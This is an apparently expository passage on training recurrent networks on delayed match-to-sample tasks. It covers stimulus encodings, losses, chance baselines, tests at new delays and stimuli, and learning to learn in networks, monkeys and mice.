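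A wrong answer doesn't show which part failed either. In another experiment, Shetty and Kreiman tested whether a repeated image received a higher recognition score than a new one after the same list. The model's trained readout ordered the two correctly 96.4% of the time. A plain comparison between the current image and the value retrieved from the same stored memory was correct 99.4% of the time. In most of the readout's failures, the information was still in memory but the readout didn't use it correctly.

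### Measurements that identify the mechanism

A correct DMS score shows that information about the sample reached the response, and little about the route it took. In a simulated network, an experimenter can find the route by reading the stored state and then interfering with it. The pure forms of storage give different results:

| Measurement | Persistent firing | Sequence | Synaptic change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
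| Decode the sample from activity late in the delay | Works | Works | Fails |
| Train a decoder early in the delay and use it late | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Set all activity to zero for a moment | Memory lost | Memory lost | Memory survives |
| Exchange synaptic strengths between trials | No effect | No effect | Answers follow the other trial's sample |

Many networks will give mixed results, as Masse and colleagues' did on the rotation task. The size of each effect then indicates how much the network relies on each form of storage. Recording a network for a while after the response would also distinguish a limit cycle from slow points, though in a brain the connections may reorganise between trials and hide the difference.

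To study the comparison, it is useful to measure the response to a repeated distractor and the match signal on error trials. If the signal is just as strong when a distractor repeats as when the sample does, it reflects familiarity. If the signal is still correct when the subject answers wrongly, the decision probably depends on something else, or the error arises when the signal is read out.

Researchers can run fewer of these tests on animals. Masse and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to measure synaptic strengths in a monkey while it performs a task. An experimenter can instead present an irrelevant stimulus during a quiet delay and check whether the brain's response to it depends on the sample. Experiments on people have recovered seemingly silent memories this way. However, faint persistent firing in cells the recording missed could shape the response just as altered synapses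 would.

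## Training a recurrent network on the task

To train a network on DMS, an experimenter has to encode the trial as numbers that specify what each input unit receives at every time step and what each output unit should produce. Networks can use many of the same shortcuts as animals, and this encoding can add new ones.

### Encoding the stimuli

Many multitask studies use the same format, in which each stimulus is a direction between 0° and 360°, such as the direction in which dots move across a screen. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, used it to train separate networks on each of 20 tasks, including DMS. Each network had 65 inputs. One was a fixation input, which is 1 while the network should withhold its response and 0 when it should respond. The other 64 formed two rings of 32 units, one for each of two "modalities",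 which stand for separate senses. The units in a ring have preferred directions 11.25° apart, and a stimulus of standard strength gives each unit an activity of

0.8 exp(−½ (d / 22.5°)²)

where d is the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred direction. A unit has an activity of 0.8 if the stimulus is exactly in its preferred direction, 0.71 if it is 11.25° away and 0.11 if it is 45° away. The angle has to be the shorter way round the circle, or 350° and 10° would seem far apart.

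Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained each network on 18 tasks in turn, so they added one rule input per task, bringing the total number of inputs to 83. A network that only does DMS doesn't need a rule input. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, use a more compact format for 15 tasks, with four sensory channels, a fixation input, 15 rule inputs and three outputs.

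A network must remember the sample more precisely if non-matching stimuli can be close to it. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the two directions match on half of the DMS trials and differ by at least 10° on the rest. A 10° difference changes the activity of the most affected input units by about 0.2. Si and Qin's input noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the difference is easy to detect in the inputs, and the hard part is remembering the sample direction precisely enough through the delay. The two stimuli can also match when they appear in different modalities, so a network can't rely on checking whether the same input unit has been active twice.

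NeuroGym, an open-source library of simulated neuroscience tasks, has two versions of DMS. In one, three test stimuli follow the sample one at a time, and exactly one matches it. The non-matching stimuli can have any direction, so about one trial in nine has a non-match within 10° of the sample. The code defines a noise level for this version but never adds noise to the stimuli.

The other version has a single test and is easier than it looks. A non-matching test is always opposite the sample, so a very rough memory of the sample's direction is enough. This is true even if a user asks for more than the default two directions.

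In the third format, which is simpler still, the two cues are each either 0 or 1. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) used this version of DMS in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* to train a spiking network, whose cells communicate by brief pulses. Each cue has its own group of 20 input cells, which fire 40 times a second if the cue is 1 and stay silent if it is 0. A third group marks the decision period, and a fourth fires at a low rate throughout the trial to keep the network from falling silent during the delay.

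### Timing and the target output

The table compares the three formats. The bottom row gives the best score for a network that remembers nothing about the sample.

| | Ring-coded format | NeuroGym, three tests | Spiking network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimuli | Any direction | Any direction | 0 or 1 |
| Length of stimuli | Varies | 500 ms each | 150 ms each |
| Delay | Varies | 1,000 ms before each test | 700 ms |
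| Correct output for a match | Respond in the direction of the test | Respond while the matching test is on | "Same" in the last 50 ms |
| Correct output for a non-match | Keep fixating | Keep fixating | "Different" in the last 50 ms |
| Score without memory | 50% | 33% | 50% |

In the three-test version, 33% is a poor baseline because every trial contains a match. If neither of the first two tests matches, the third must, so the network never has to compare the third test with the sample. A network that could hold the sample only through the first delay would still score 67%, because it would be right whenever the first test matched and could otherwise always respond to the second, which would be the match half the time. Showing that a memory outlasts an intervening stimulus therefore requires a score above 67%.

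In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks of each of three types on this version. Ordinary networks averaged 92% correct. Networks whose input and output passed through separate groups of units averaged 74%, and 76% when training also pushed their connections towards the spatial layout of the brain. The last two averages are far above 33% but not far above 67%. Scoring trials separately by match position would show whether these networks did worse when they had to remember the sample past the first test.

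The code for this version picks each non-matching direction at random from a continuous range, so distractors practically never repeat exactly, although the documentation mentions "potentially repeating distractors". As in Miller and colleagues' standard task, only the sample repeats, so a network can succeed by responding to any repetition. Ruling out this strategy requires adding ABBA trials.

### The loss and the learning rule

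Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Si and Qin square the error of each output at each time step and take a weighted average. The weight is 1 before the response period, 0 for the first 100 milliseconds of it, and 5 after that. The 100 milliseconds give the network time to react. They also double the weight of the fixation output to discourage early responses.

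Beyh and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss at every time step, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct action. In the three-test version, responding is correct during only 500 of the trial's 5,300 milliseconds, so a network that never responds is right 91% of the time but gets every trial wrong. The networks with a brain-like layout scored 0% early in training, probably because they had first learned not to respond. *Leveraging Dale's Principle* reduces this problem by giving the fixation output a weight of 0.05 in the loss and the response outputs a weight of 1.

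Barretto-Bittar and colleagues apply the loss only in the last 50 milliseconds of the trial. The loss therefore doesn't reward the network for producing no output earlier, but it also provides no feedback until a second after the sample appears.

Recurrent networks are usually trained with backpropagation through time, which works backwards through every time step to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss. An optimiser, usually Adam, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Si and Qin used up to 5,000 updates for each task, each with 1,024 trials.

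It is hard to see how a brain could work backwards through a trial like this, so some modellers look for rules that use only information available at each connection. In one of them, e-prop, each connection keeps a fading trace of recent activity in the cells it joins. When an error signal arrives, the weight changes by

learning rate × error signal × trace

added up over time. Most cells in Barretto-Bittar and colleagues' network receive no direct error signal. They therefore let the signal spread to neighbouring cells, as some chemicals do in the brain, and found that the network learned DMS better than with ordinary e-prop. Backpropagation still did better than either.

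The number of trials a network needs varies widely. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* used another local learning rule to train networks on DNMS with two possible stimuli. The median network took 843 trials to reach 95% accuracy over 100 consecutive trials. Beyh and colleagues' ordinary networks needed about 4,000 rounds of 80 trials, or about 320,000 in total, to approach their final accuracy. The tasks and criteria differ too much to tell from these numbers which learning rule is more efficient. Trial counts are more useful for comparing networks trained on the same version of the task.

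### What two binary stimuli can show

With two binary stimuli, it is possible to work out exactly what a given score requires. The correct answers are:

| Sample | Test | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | same |
| 0 | 1 | different |
| 1 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 1 | same |

A very simple rule would multiply each stimulus by a weight, add the results and answer "same" if the total exceeds a threshold c:

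a × sample + b × test > c

No choice of a, b and c gets all four pairs right. To answer "same" for both matching pairs, the rule needs 0 > c and a + b > c. Adding these gives a + b > 2c. To answer "different" for both non-matching pairs, it needs a ≤ c and b ≤ c, which add up to a + b ≤ 2c. The two results contradict each other. Answering "same" below the threshold instead fails by the same argument with the inequalities reversed.

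The rule can get three of the four pairs right, though. If a and b are 1 and c is 1.5, its output is "same" only when both stimuli are 1, so it is wrong only on 0 followed by 0. If the four pairs are equally frequent, its accuracy is 75%.

A score of 75% therefore requires some memory of the sample, since a network that used only the test stimulus couldn't beat 50%. But it doesn't require comparing the two stimuli, because each can contribute to the answer on its own. The experimenter can check for such a rule by scoring the four pairs separately. A network that uses one gets three pairs right and the fourth wrong, while a network that compares the stimuli but sometimes loses the sample will usually make errors on several pairs.

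The limit also depends on how often each pair appears. If 0 followed by 0 made up only 10% of trials, a rule that fails only on that pair would score 90%. Scores also vary by chance, especially on short tests. Barretto-Bittar and colleagues tested their networks on 512 trials. If the four pairs are equally common, the same rule will usually score between 71% and 79% on a test of that size, but it could easily score 83% on 100 trials.

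Adding more stimuli doesn't raise the limit. Suppose a network can assign any number to each possible sample and any number to each possible test, and answers "same" if the two numbers in a trial add up to more than a threshold. Any two directions form two matching pairs and two non-matching pairs, and by the same proof, the network must get at least one of the four wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 75% if half of the trials match, all directions are equally common and each non-matching pair is as common as its reverse. The network can reach 75% by answering "different" only if the test has a larger angle than the sample, which is right on every match and half of the non-matches.

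### A comparison built by hand

Two extra units are enough to get past 75%. Let m be the remembered sample and s the test stimulus, and let both feed two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, m + s − 1)

h2 = max(0, 1 − m − s)

The network answers "same" if h1 + h2 is greater than 0.5. The first unit is active only if both stimuli are 1, and the second only if both are 0:

| m | s | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Answer |
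| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | same |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same |

The max function lets each hidden unit ignore the pairs it isn't meant to detect, which a single weighted sum can't do.

So far, the memory is perfect. Now suppose that m shrinks by 2% at every time step of the delay, so that a sample of 1 leaves a memory of 0.98ⁿ after n steps. After 34 steps m is 0.503, and the network still gets every trial right. One step later m is 0.493. If the test is 1, h1 is 0.493, which is below the threshold, so the network wrongly outputs "different". If the test is 0, h2 is 0.507, so it wrongly outputs "same". Every trial with a sample of 1 is therefore wrong. A sample of 0 leaves nothing to shrink, so those trials are still right, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50% in one step.

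Even when the network scores 50%, m still differs between the samples. It is 0.493 after one and 0 after the other, but the readout treats both values as 0. Scoring the two samples separately would reveal this, whereas an experimenter who saw only the 50% might conclude that the network was guessing or had lost the sample. It would also help to check how close h1 + h2 is to the threshold, because after 30 steps, when m is 0.545, the network still makes no errors but is close to failing.

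Coding the stimuli as −1 and +1 removes the sudden failure. The hidden units can then be max(0, m + s) and max(0, −m − s), with a threshold of 1 on their total. The total is more than 1 for a match and less than 1 for a non-match, however much m has shrunk, so the network keeps working until m is too small to distinguish from noise. Accuracy at longer delays can therefore depend on how the stimuli are coded, even when the memory fades at the same rate.

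### Testing delays outside the training range

A fixed training delay can produce a memory that works only at that delay. The hand-built network, for example, could handle a 35-step delay by doubling m before passing it to the hidden units. But with no delay, a sample of 1 would then count as 2, and the network would answer "same" when the test was 0. Shorter delays are therefore worth testing as well as longer ones.

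At 20 milliseconds per step, which is common in the ring-coded format, 35 steps last 700 milliseconds. Barretto-Bittar and colleagues used the same delay on every trial for their spiking network. Their results show that the network can learn the task with that delay, but not whether it could perform the task with a delay of 500 or 900 milliseconds without more training.

Varying the delay during training helps, but the network may still do poorly at delays outside the training range. Diaz, Beyer and Hesse (2026), in *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks*, trained 50 networks to report which of two stimuli was larger, with delays of 400 to 900 milliseconds. The networks were right 95.9% of the time within that range, but only 78.8% at delays of 1,200 to 1,800 milliseconds. This task is easier than DMS in one respect, because a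 single weighted sum, the first stimulus minus the second, gives the answer. The drop at longer delays is therefore more likely to come from the memory than from difficulty with the comparison.

Diaz and colleagues trained another 50 networks on the same task while randomly strengthening some of their inhibitory connections, to imitate the effects of chronic stress. With the connections back to normal, these networks also scored 95.9% at the trained delays, so accuracy there did not distinguish the two groups. At the longer delays, they scored only 67.3%.

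Shetty and Kreiman's model, by contrast, did just as well at twice its longest training delay. The experimenter has to test each network at delays longer than those used in training, and should report accuracy at each delay rather than one average. If a test mixes equal numbers of trained and longer delays, Diaz and colleagues' first group would average about 87%, but a network that does moderately well at every delay could have the same average.

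### Testing new stimuli

With two binary cues, there are only four possible trials apart from noise, and the network will have been trained on all of them very early on. Barretto-Bittar and colleagues generated their 512 test trials independently of the training trials, so the test includes new noise but no new cue pairs. It checks whether the network can handle new noise, but it can't rule out that the network memorised an answer for each of the four pairs, just as a test with two colours can't rule out memorisation in a pigeon.

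Si and Qin left two delayed match-to-category tasks out of their experiment for a similar reason. These tasks use a small set of directions, so training and test trials overlap a great deal even when generated separately.

With continuous directions, test stimuli will almost always be new, but a network trained on 40° and 42° doesn't have to generalise far to handle 41°, which activates nearly the same input units. Leaving a whole arc of directions out of training is a harder test. In the ring-coded format, a unit's activity falls to a tenth of its peak about 48° from its preferred direction, so the missing arc would have to be nearly 100° wide for the unit at its centre to receive almost no input during training.

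The network may well fail such a test, because training has hardly adjusted the weights from the units in the middle of the arc. Failure would show that it had not learned a matching rule that works for every direction. Its memory could still be good, so the experimenter should also check whether it can match the same directions with little or no delay.

### What success after direct training shows

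If a network performs well after training on DMS, its architecture can hold the sample and compare it with the test, and its learning rule can find weights that make it do so. This result is useful to experimenters studying the architecture or the learning rule. Beyh and colleagues trained three types of network with the same number of units on the same task, so the differences in their scores reflect the constraints on their connections. The brain-like layout barely improved the final accuracy of networks with separate input and output units, but it cut the training they needed by almost half.

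A network's success at the task is limited evidence of how much of the solution it had to learn, because part of the solution may be built in. In Barretto-Bittar and colleagues' network, half of the cells become harder to excite after they fire. This effect fades with a time constant of 1,400 milliseconds, so about 61% of it is left after a 700-millisecond delay. The modellers chose that time constant to suit the task's memory demands. The network still had to learn to use this slow change, but it started with a memory trace that lasted about as long as the task required.

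Success also doesn't show that the units worked together to remember the sample. *Training biologically plausible recurrent neural networks on cognitive tasks with long-term dependencies* points out that networks can learn a set of tasks that includes DMS even if each unit's only recurrent connection is to itself. The modellers considered such solutions unrealistic, so they used separate units for input and output, which forces information to pass between units.

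A network with a high score may still fail with a longer delay, an unfamiliar direction, a repeated distractor or a second item to remember, so the score does not measure memory in general. Each of these conditions needs its own test.

Direct training is even weaker evidence of whether a network can learn a new task, because the experimenter supplies the matching rule by correcting the network's answers, often over hundreds of thousands of trials. The hand-built network would only need to swap its two answers to perform delayed non-match-to-sample (DNMS). But if its weights are fixed and it has no rule input, it will keep following the matching rule however often it is wrong.

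Direct training is still a useful control for an experiment that holds DMS out, because it tests whether the architecture can learn the task at all. If it can't, its failure on the held-out task may have nothing to do with transfer.

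## Learning one task, transferring it, and learning to learn

Success on a held-out DMS test can support several claims. The network may solve new trials of a task it has practised, perform DMS without practice, learn DMS faster because of earlier tasks, or have become better at learning. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What changes | Where the change is stored | What would show it |
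| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves new trials of a trained task | Training on DMS adds the rule; in the test, only the memory of each sample changes | Rule in the weights, sample in activity or fast-changing synapses | Accuracy on fresh DMS trials with frozen weights |
| Performs DMS zero-shot | Other tasks shape the weights; in the test, an instruction selects how the network uses them | Weights from other tasks, and activity that carries the instruction | Accuracy on DMS before any feedback on it |
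| Transfers earlier learning to DMS | Other tasks leave a better starting point, and practice on DMS adds the rule | Usually the weights | Trials needed to learn DMS, compared with an untrained copy of the network |
| Has learned to learn | Learning becomes faster or better from one task to the next | Weights, or the settings of the learning rule | A learning curve for every task in a long series |

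Zero-shot performance of DMS requires some kind of instruction. The same stimuli have opposite correct answers in DMS and DNMS, so a network that scored 90% on DMS without instruction or feedback would have done so because it happened to be biased towards matching, and it would score 10% on DNMS.

Transfer and learning to learn are easier to confuse. Suppose two networks learn five equally difficult tasks, with DMS last, and need these numbers of trials (the figures are invented):

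| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | DMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 2,000 | 600 | 590 | 610 | 600 |
| Network B | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 150 | 80 |

Both networks learn DMS much faster than an untrained network would. But network A gains as much from one earlier task as from four, so it shows transfer without further improvement in learning. The DMS column alone doesn't reveal whether the benefit built up over the series. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the number of tasks that come before DMS.

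According to Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew this distinction in 1942. He called progress along one learning curve "proto-learning" and the steepening of the curves from one experiment to the next "deutero-learning."

An animal can also learn quickly without any zero-shot ability. In a 1998 experiment that Thomas describes, three rats had to find the one ball of three that smelled different, with a new problem every five trials. On the first trial of a new problem they did no better than chance, so they had not learned to pick the odd one out. On the second trial of problems 16 to 30, they were right 87% of the time, so one trial was usually enough to learn which smell to choose.

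### Harlow's monkeys

A 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow made second-trial accuracy the standard measure of learning to learn. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for several trials, whichever side it was on, and then a new pair replaced them. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews the experiment and two decades of later work.

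The monkeys could only guess on the first trial of a problem, but they could then get the second trial right by choosing the same object again if it had hidden food and switching if it had not. Psychologists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". The monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials over the first 8 problems, and on more than 90% over the last 112 of the 344 problems.

The monkeys could not have done this by remembering which objects were correct, because each pair was new. Getting used to the apparatus probably doesn't explain it either, since monkeys in such experiments usually practise moving objects and collecting food beforehand. Harlow called the result a "learning set".

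It is less clear what the monkeys had learned. Harlow showed that their errors followed patterns, such as returning to a preferred object, favouring one side, or trying the other object after a success, so part of learning to learn may be giving up such habits. Medin prefers the explanation that feedback from expected rewards generalises from one problem to the next, and argues that the monkeys need not have formed a complex abstract rule.

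Researchers later used learning sets to rank species, with misleading results. After 1,800 visual problems, rats were only 60% correct on the second trial, but rats working with smells did well after 15 problems.

### A DMS trial as a two-trial Harlow problem

When its two stimuli are binary, DMS has the same table of correct answers as a simplified Harlow problem. Miconi shows this in an appendix to *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2023), which reports an experiment that withholds DMS from networks with plastic weights. The simplified problem always uses the same two objects, 0 and 1, and has only two trials. On the first trial, the experimenter lifts one object while the monkey watches, and on the second, the monkey chooses.

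| Object lifted (sample) | Food under it? (test stimulus) | Where the food is (correct response) | DMS answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no (0) | object 1 | same (1) |
| 0 | yes (1) | object 0 | different (0) |
| 1 | no (0) | object 0 | different (0) |
| 1 | yes (1) | object 1 | same (1) |

In the top row, the monkey sees no food under object 0, so it should choose object 1. In DMS, both stimuli are 0, so the correct response is "same", which is also coded as 1. The other rows work the same way.

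The equivalence leaves out the new objects that made Harlow's result interesting. Miconi acknowledges that four possible sequences are too few to assess generalisation. Training on a fixed pair can still produce a general strategy. Medin describes chimpanzees that practised with one pair of objects while the experimenter repeatedly switched which one was correct. When they moved on to new pairs, they immediately did well on the second trial. Monkeys that had 840 trials on two ordinary problems benefited much less. So a subject that has mastered the four-row table may or may not have a strategy that works for other objects.

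Having the experimenter make the first choice also changes the task more than the table shows. Harlow's monkeys had to explore and learn from their own choices. When an experimenter instead presents a single object on the first trial, monkeys learn more from finding no food under it than from finding food. In one unpublished experiment, this difference was five times the usual 10%, and the monkeys seemed to learn almost nothing from a rewarded first trial. Medin suspects that their preparation had taught them to ignore single objects that hid food. Such monkeys would do worse on the two "yes" rows of the table, and DMS with neutral stimuli has no corresponding difference.

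The same process also has a different name in each task. Finding out where the food is counts as learning in Harlow's problem, while keeping the sample in mind counts as memory in DMS. One Harlow problem corresponds to one DMS trial, so on this reading any network that has mastered binary DMS has a learning set. Miconi concedes that "learning to memorize" is arguably a better name for it. It would be misleading to cite the equivalence as evidence that a network trained on DMS can learn new tasks.

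### Slow learning that builds a fast learner

A network can also learn a new problem while its weights stay fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained recurrent networks to do this with two nested learning loops. In the outer loop, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many problems to increase the total reward. In the inner loop, the network works on one problem, and its activity carries what it has learned from each trial to the next.

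In Wang and colleagues' simplest experiment, each problem was a pair of slot machines that paid out with different, unknown probabilities. The network made 100 choices between the two machines before a new pair replaced them. Its inputs were its previous choice, the resulting reward and the trial number. The researchers trained the network on 20,000 such problems, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones.

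With its weights frozen, the network still shifted towards the better machine as it received rewards. It lost less reward than two well-known algorithms designed for such problems, although it did not match the optimal strategy. Without the reward input, networks performed at chance, which shows that they had relied on learning from feedback within each problem rather than on a fixed strategy.

The outer loop favours this kind of learning because its weight updates are based on total reward over the whole run of 100 choices. A weight change that helps the network make better use of early outcomes will increase the reward it collects later in the run. The way the network learns to learn can differ from the algorithm that trained its weights, and it suits the kind of problems the network was trained on.

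#### What this would mean for DMS

Suppose a network has trained on both DMS and DNMS, receiving feedback as an input but no rule input. At the start of a run, nothing in its input identifies the task, so its first answer is a guess. If it answers "same" to two identical stimuli and gets a reward, the task must be DMS. An ideal learner would therefore make no errors after the first trial.

If the task could be anything, the network needs more evidence. There are 16 ways to assign two answers to the four pairs of binary stimuli, and feedback on each new pair halves the number of possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. When the pairs appear at random and equally often, it takes

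4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 8.3

trials on average to see all four. An ideal learner would guess the first time it saw each pair, making two errors on average, and none after that. This gives a benchmark for learning curves on the binary task. A network that needs hundreds of trials is using its feedback far less efficiently than it could.

Learning that fits the training tasks too closely can hurt performance on a held-out one. Suppose a network is trained on all 16 tasks except DMS and DNMS, then tested on DMS. During the test, it learns that the answer is "same" for 0 followed by 0, and "different" for 0 followed by 1 and for 1 followed by 0. Only one training task matches all three answers, and in that task the answer for 1 followed by 1 is "different". A network that relied fully on its training would give that answer, which is wrong for DMS. If it never used a rule from outside its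 training tasks, it could not score above 75% on DMS.

#### Evidence from mice

Wang and others proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. They suggested that the chemical messenger dopamine guides slow changes in the cortex's synapses, which produce a circuit that can learn quickly through its activity. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested the idea in mice, focusing on a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

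The mice chose between a left and a right spout. One spout was more likely to deliver water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues then interfered separately with synaptic change and with activity:

| Intervention in orbitofrontal cortex | When | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
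| Block lasting strengthening of synapses after each choice | Throughout 30 training sessions | Mice improved more slowly |
| Block it in the same way | In alternate sessions, after mice became experts | No detectable effect |
| Silence activity before the choice | On about 13% of experts' trials | Recent rewards largely stopped influencing the choice |

This matches the prediction of the two-loop account, in which acquiring the skill requires synaptic change and using it requires neural activity. Silencing mainly affected the next choice, which suggests that other brain areas also store information about recent rewards.

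The null result in expert mice comes from only five animals, and the block left some other kinds of synaptic change intact, including the short-lived kind that can store a sample in simulated networks. The mice got better at adjusting to each switch, like the chimpanzees that practised with one pair of objects, but they did the same task throughout, so the experiment did not test whether they would learn a different task faster.

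### Learning to learn without an objective for it

Wang's outer loop rewards good learning within each problem. In *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn to learn without such an objective. They trained recurrent networks of 100 units on a long series of problems, changing the weights only to improve performance on the current problem.

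A problem consisted of two random stimuli, each paired with one of two responses. The network received a stimulus for half a second and responded after a one-second delay. Like symbolic matching, this task requires memory across the delay, but it has no second stimulus to compare with the first. Once its average error over 50 consecutive trials was low enough, the network kept its weights and moved on to a new pair of stimuli.

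The networks took a few thousand trials to learn the first problem and a few hundred to learn the second. The number kept falling over the next few hundred problems, then levelled off at 21.33 ± 3.85 trials across 30 networks. That is shorter than the 50-trial window, so the count presumably leaves out the final run of good trials. Well-trained monkeys need 15 to 20 trials for similar problems.

Goudar and colleagues described the decline from the second problem onwards with

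trials(p) = s exp(−(p − 1)/τ) + a

where p is the number of the problem, a is the plateau, s sets how far above it the network starts, and τ is the number of problems over which the excess falls to 37% of its earlier value. The average τ was about 48. If the second problem took 300 trials, a network with average values would need about 124 trials around problem 50.

They left the first problem out of this curve because, on that problem, an untrained network must also learn to wait and to produce the two responses. The large drop after the first problem is ordinary transfer of those skills, while the long decline afterwards is better evidence of learning to learn. The same distinction matters for animals. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that mice doing a series of problems made fewer and fewer pokes in the wrong order, and that this improvement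 continued after the first problem.

#### What the networks reused

To find out what carried over, Goudar and colleagues looked for patterns of activity common to the first 50 problems. They found a "decision subspace", a small set of patterns that combine in different amounts as the trial proceeds. It had two or three dimensions but accounted for about 89% of the variation in activity. Some of these patterns held back the response until the end of the delay, and others selected one of the two responses. The network could learn a new problem by connecting the new stimuli to patterns it already had.

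To test whether this reuse caused the faster learning, they changed how the output units read the network's activity after the first problem. The output weights then stayed frozen while the network learned a second problem:

| Output weights before the second problem | Speed of learning |
| --- | --- |
| Left as they were | Much faster than the first problem |
| Changed only in how they read stimulus-related activity | Much faster than the first problem |
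| Changed to read stimulus-related activity instead of the decision subspace | As slow as the first problem |

In the bottom row, the old decision patterns no longer controlled the responses, so the network had to develop new patterns. The middle row makes it unlikely that disturbing the output weights in just any way would have slowed learning. Together, the two rows are strong evidence that reuse of the old patterns explains the gain between the first and second problems.

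The evidence about the later improvement is less direct. New stimuli tend to distort the existing decision patterns, and most of the weight change during a problem counteracts this distortion. According to Goudar and colleagues, the changes from earlier problems build up and make the patterns harder to distort, so each later problem needs smaller changes. Problems with smaller recurrent-weight changes did take fewer trials, but the output-weight experiment tested only the second problem.

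It is also unclear how far the benefit extends. Networks that had learned a problem with two stimuli were faster at learning one with three, and reused the same patterns. DMS would be a bigger step, because none of these problems required comparing two stimuli. A network could reuse its ability to wait and respond, but still have to learn the matching rule from scratch.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

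Wang's networks learned new problems through activity, while Goudar's had to change their weights for each one. Russin, Pavlick and Frank call these in-context and in-weight learning in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025). In-context learning uses examples or instructions in the network's input and can work with frozen weights. In-weight learning stores the effects of experience in the weights, usually through many small corrections.

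A single network can learn both by changing its weights and in context, and success at one reduces the other. Training changes the weights in response to errors, so they change little once the network can quickly find the answer in context. With a cross-entropy loss, for example, the error signal at the correct output is 1 minus the probability the network gives the right answer. This is 0.5 when the network splits its probability evenly between two answers, but only 0.01 when it gives the right one a probability of 99%.

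Russin and colleagues demonstrated this with Transformers. They trained the networks on many categorisation tasks in which one feature of an item determined its category. The networks could then learn new tasks of this kind from 32 examples with their weights frozen, but they did poorly when the category depended on the combination of both features. If the weights were free to change, the resulting errors caused much larger weight changes, and the networks switched to in-weight learning.

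Relying on context reduces retention. In another task, the networks learned where to place coloured animals on a grid. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked access to some of the earlier examples, so the networks learned more slowly and made more errors. But when the researchers later removed all the examples, these networks remembered more, because the errors had changed their weights. Similarly, people learn more slowly when they have more to hold in working memory, but retain more afterwards.

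In a held-out DMS test, an experimenter should therefore find out where the network stored the rule. One way is to let the network practise with feedback, clear its activity and any record of earlier trials, and test it again without feedback. If the score stays high, the rule is in the weights. If the score falls back to its starting level, the network had probably learned the rule in context, so the drop doesn't show that it failed to learn the task.

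Freezing the weights during practice is a useful second check. A network like Wang's could still improve, but one like Goudar's could not, because it receives no feedback as input.

### Four nested loops

Miconi sorts these kinds of learning into nested loops. A repeated process counts as a learning loop if the learner acquires, stores and uses new, unpredictable information within a single pass. A DMS trial qualifies because the subject takes in an unpredictable sample and uses it before the trial ends, but a single pull of a slot machine does not, since its result can help only with later pulls. One loop is "meta" to another if what the learner gains in the first is expected to improve learning in the second.

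| Loop | Repeats over | What it learns | Example from DMS | Where it is stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode | Moments within a trial | Information for this trial | The sample was red | Activity |
| Task | Trials | The structure of the task | Choose the stimulus that matches | Plastic weights, sometimes with activity |
| Lifetime | Tasks | Knowledge that several tasks share | Wait for the test stimulus before responding | Plastic weights |
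| Evolution | Lifetimes | The ability to learn tasks | A brain or network that can learn the matching rule from rewards | Genome: the starting weights and how easily each can change |

The storage column describes Miconi's network, and other networks store information differently. Goudar's networks match it up to the lifetime loop, and they store both the current problem and the knowledge shared by all problems in the same weights. Wang's networks store what they learn about the current problem in activity and only the shared knowledge in the weights. Wang and colleagues call a run of 100 choices an "episode", which corresponds to the task loop here. If one of Wang's networks had to learn DMS with frozen weights, its activity would have to hold each sample for about a second and the matching rule for the rest of the run.

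## Withholding the task from networks that are told which task to do

A network that receives an instruction might not need the practice trials that other networks need to discover the matching rule from feedback. In one common design, a single network learns many tasks, and a rule input that stays on throughout each trial identifies the current task. The experimenter can specify a new task by combining the rule inputs of known tasks, describing the task in words, or briefly training a new rule input while all the other weights stay fixed.

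In the simplest networks of this kind, all three methods come down to the same thing. With the rule input written separately, the network's equation is

r(t+1) = f(W r(t) + U s(t) + b)

where s(t) contains the stimuli and the fixation signal, and b is a list with one number for each unit. Each task has its own b, which pushes every unit up or down by a constant amount for the whole trial. W and U are the same for every task. To get a new task out of a trained network without changing W or U, the experimenter has to find a b that makes the network perform it.

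### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

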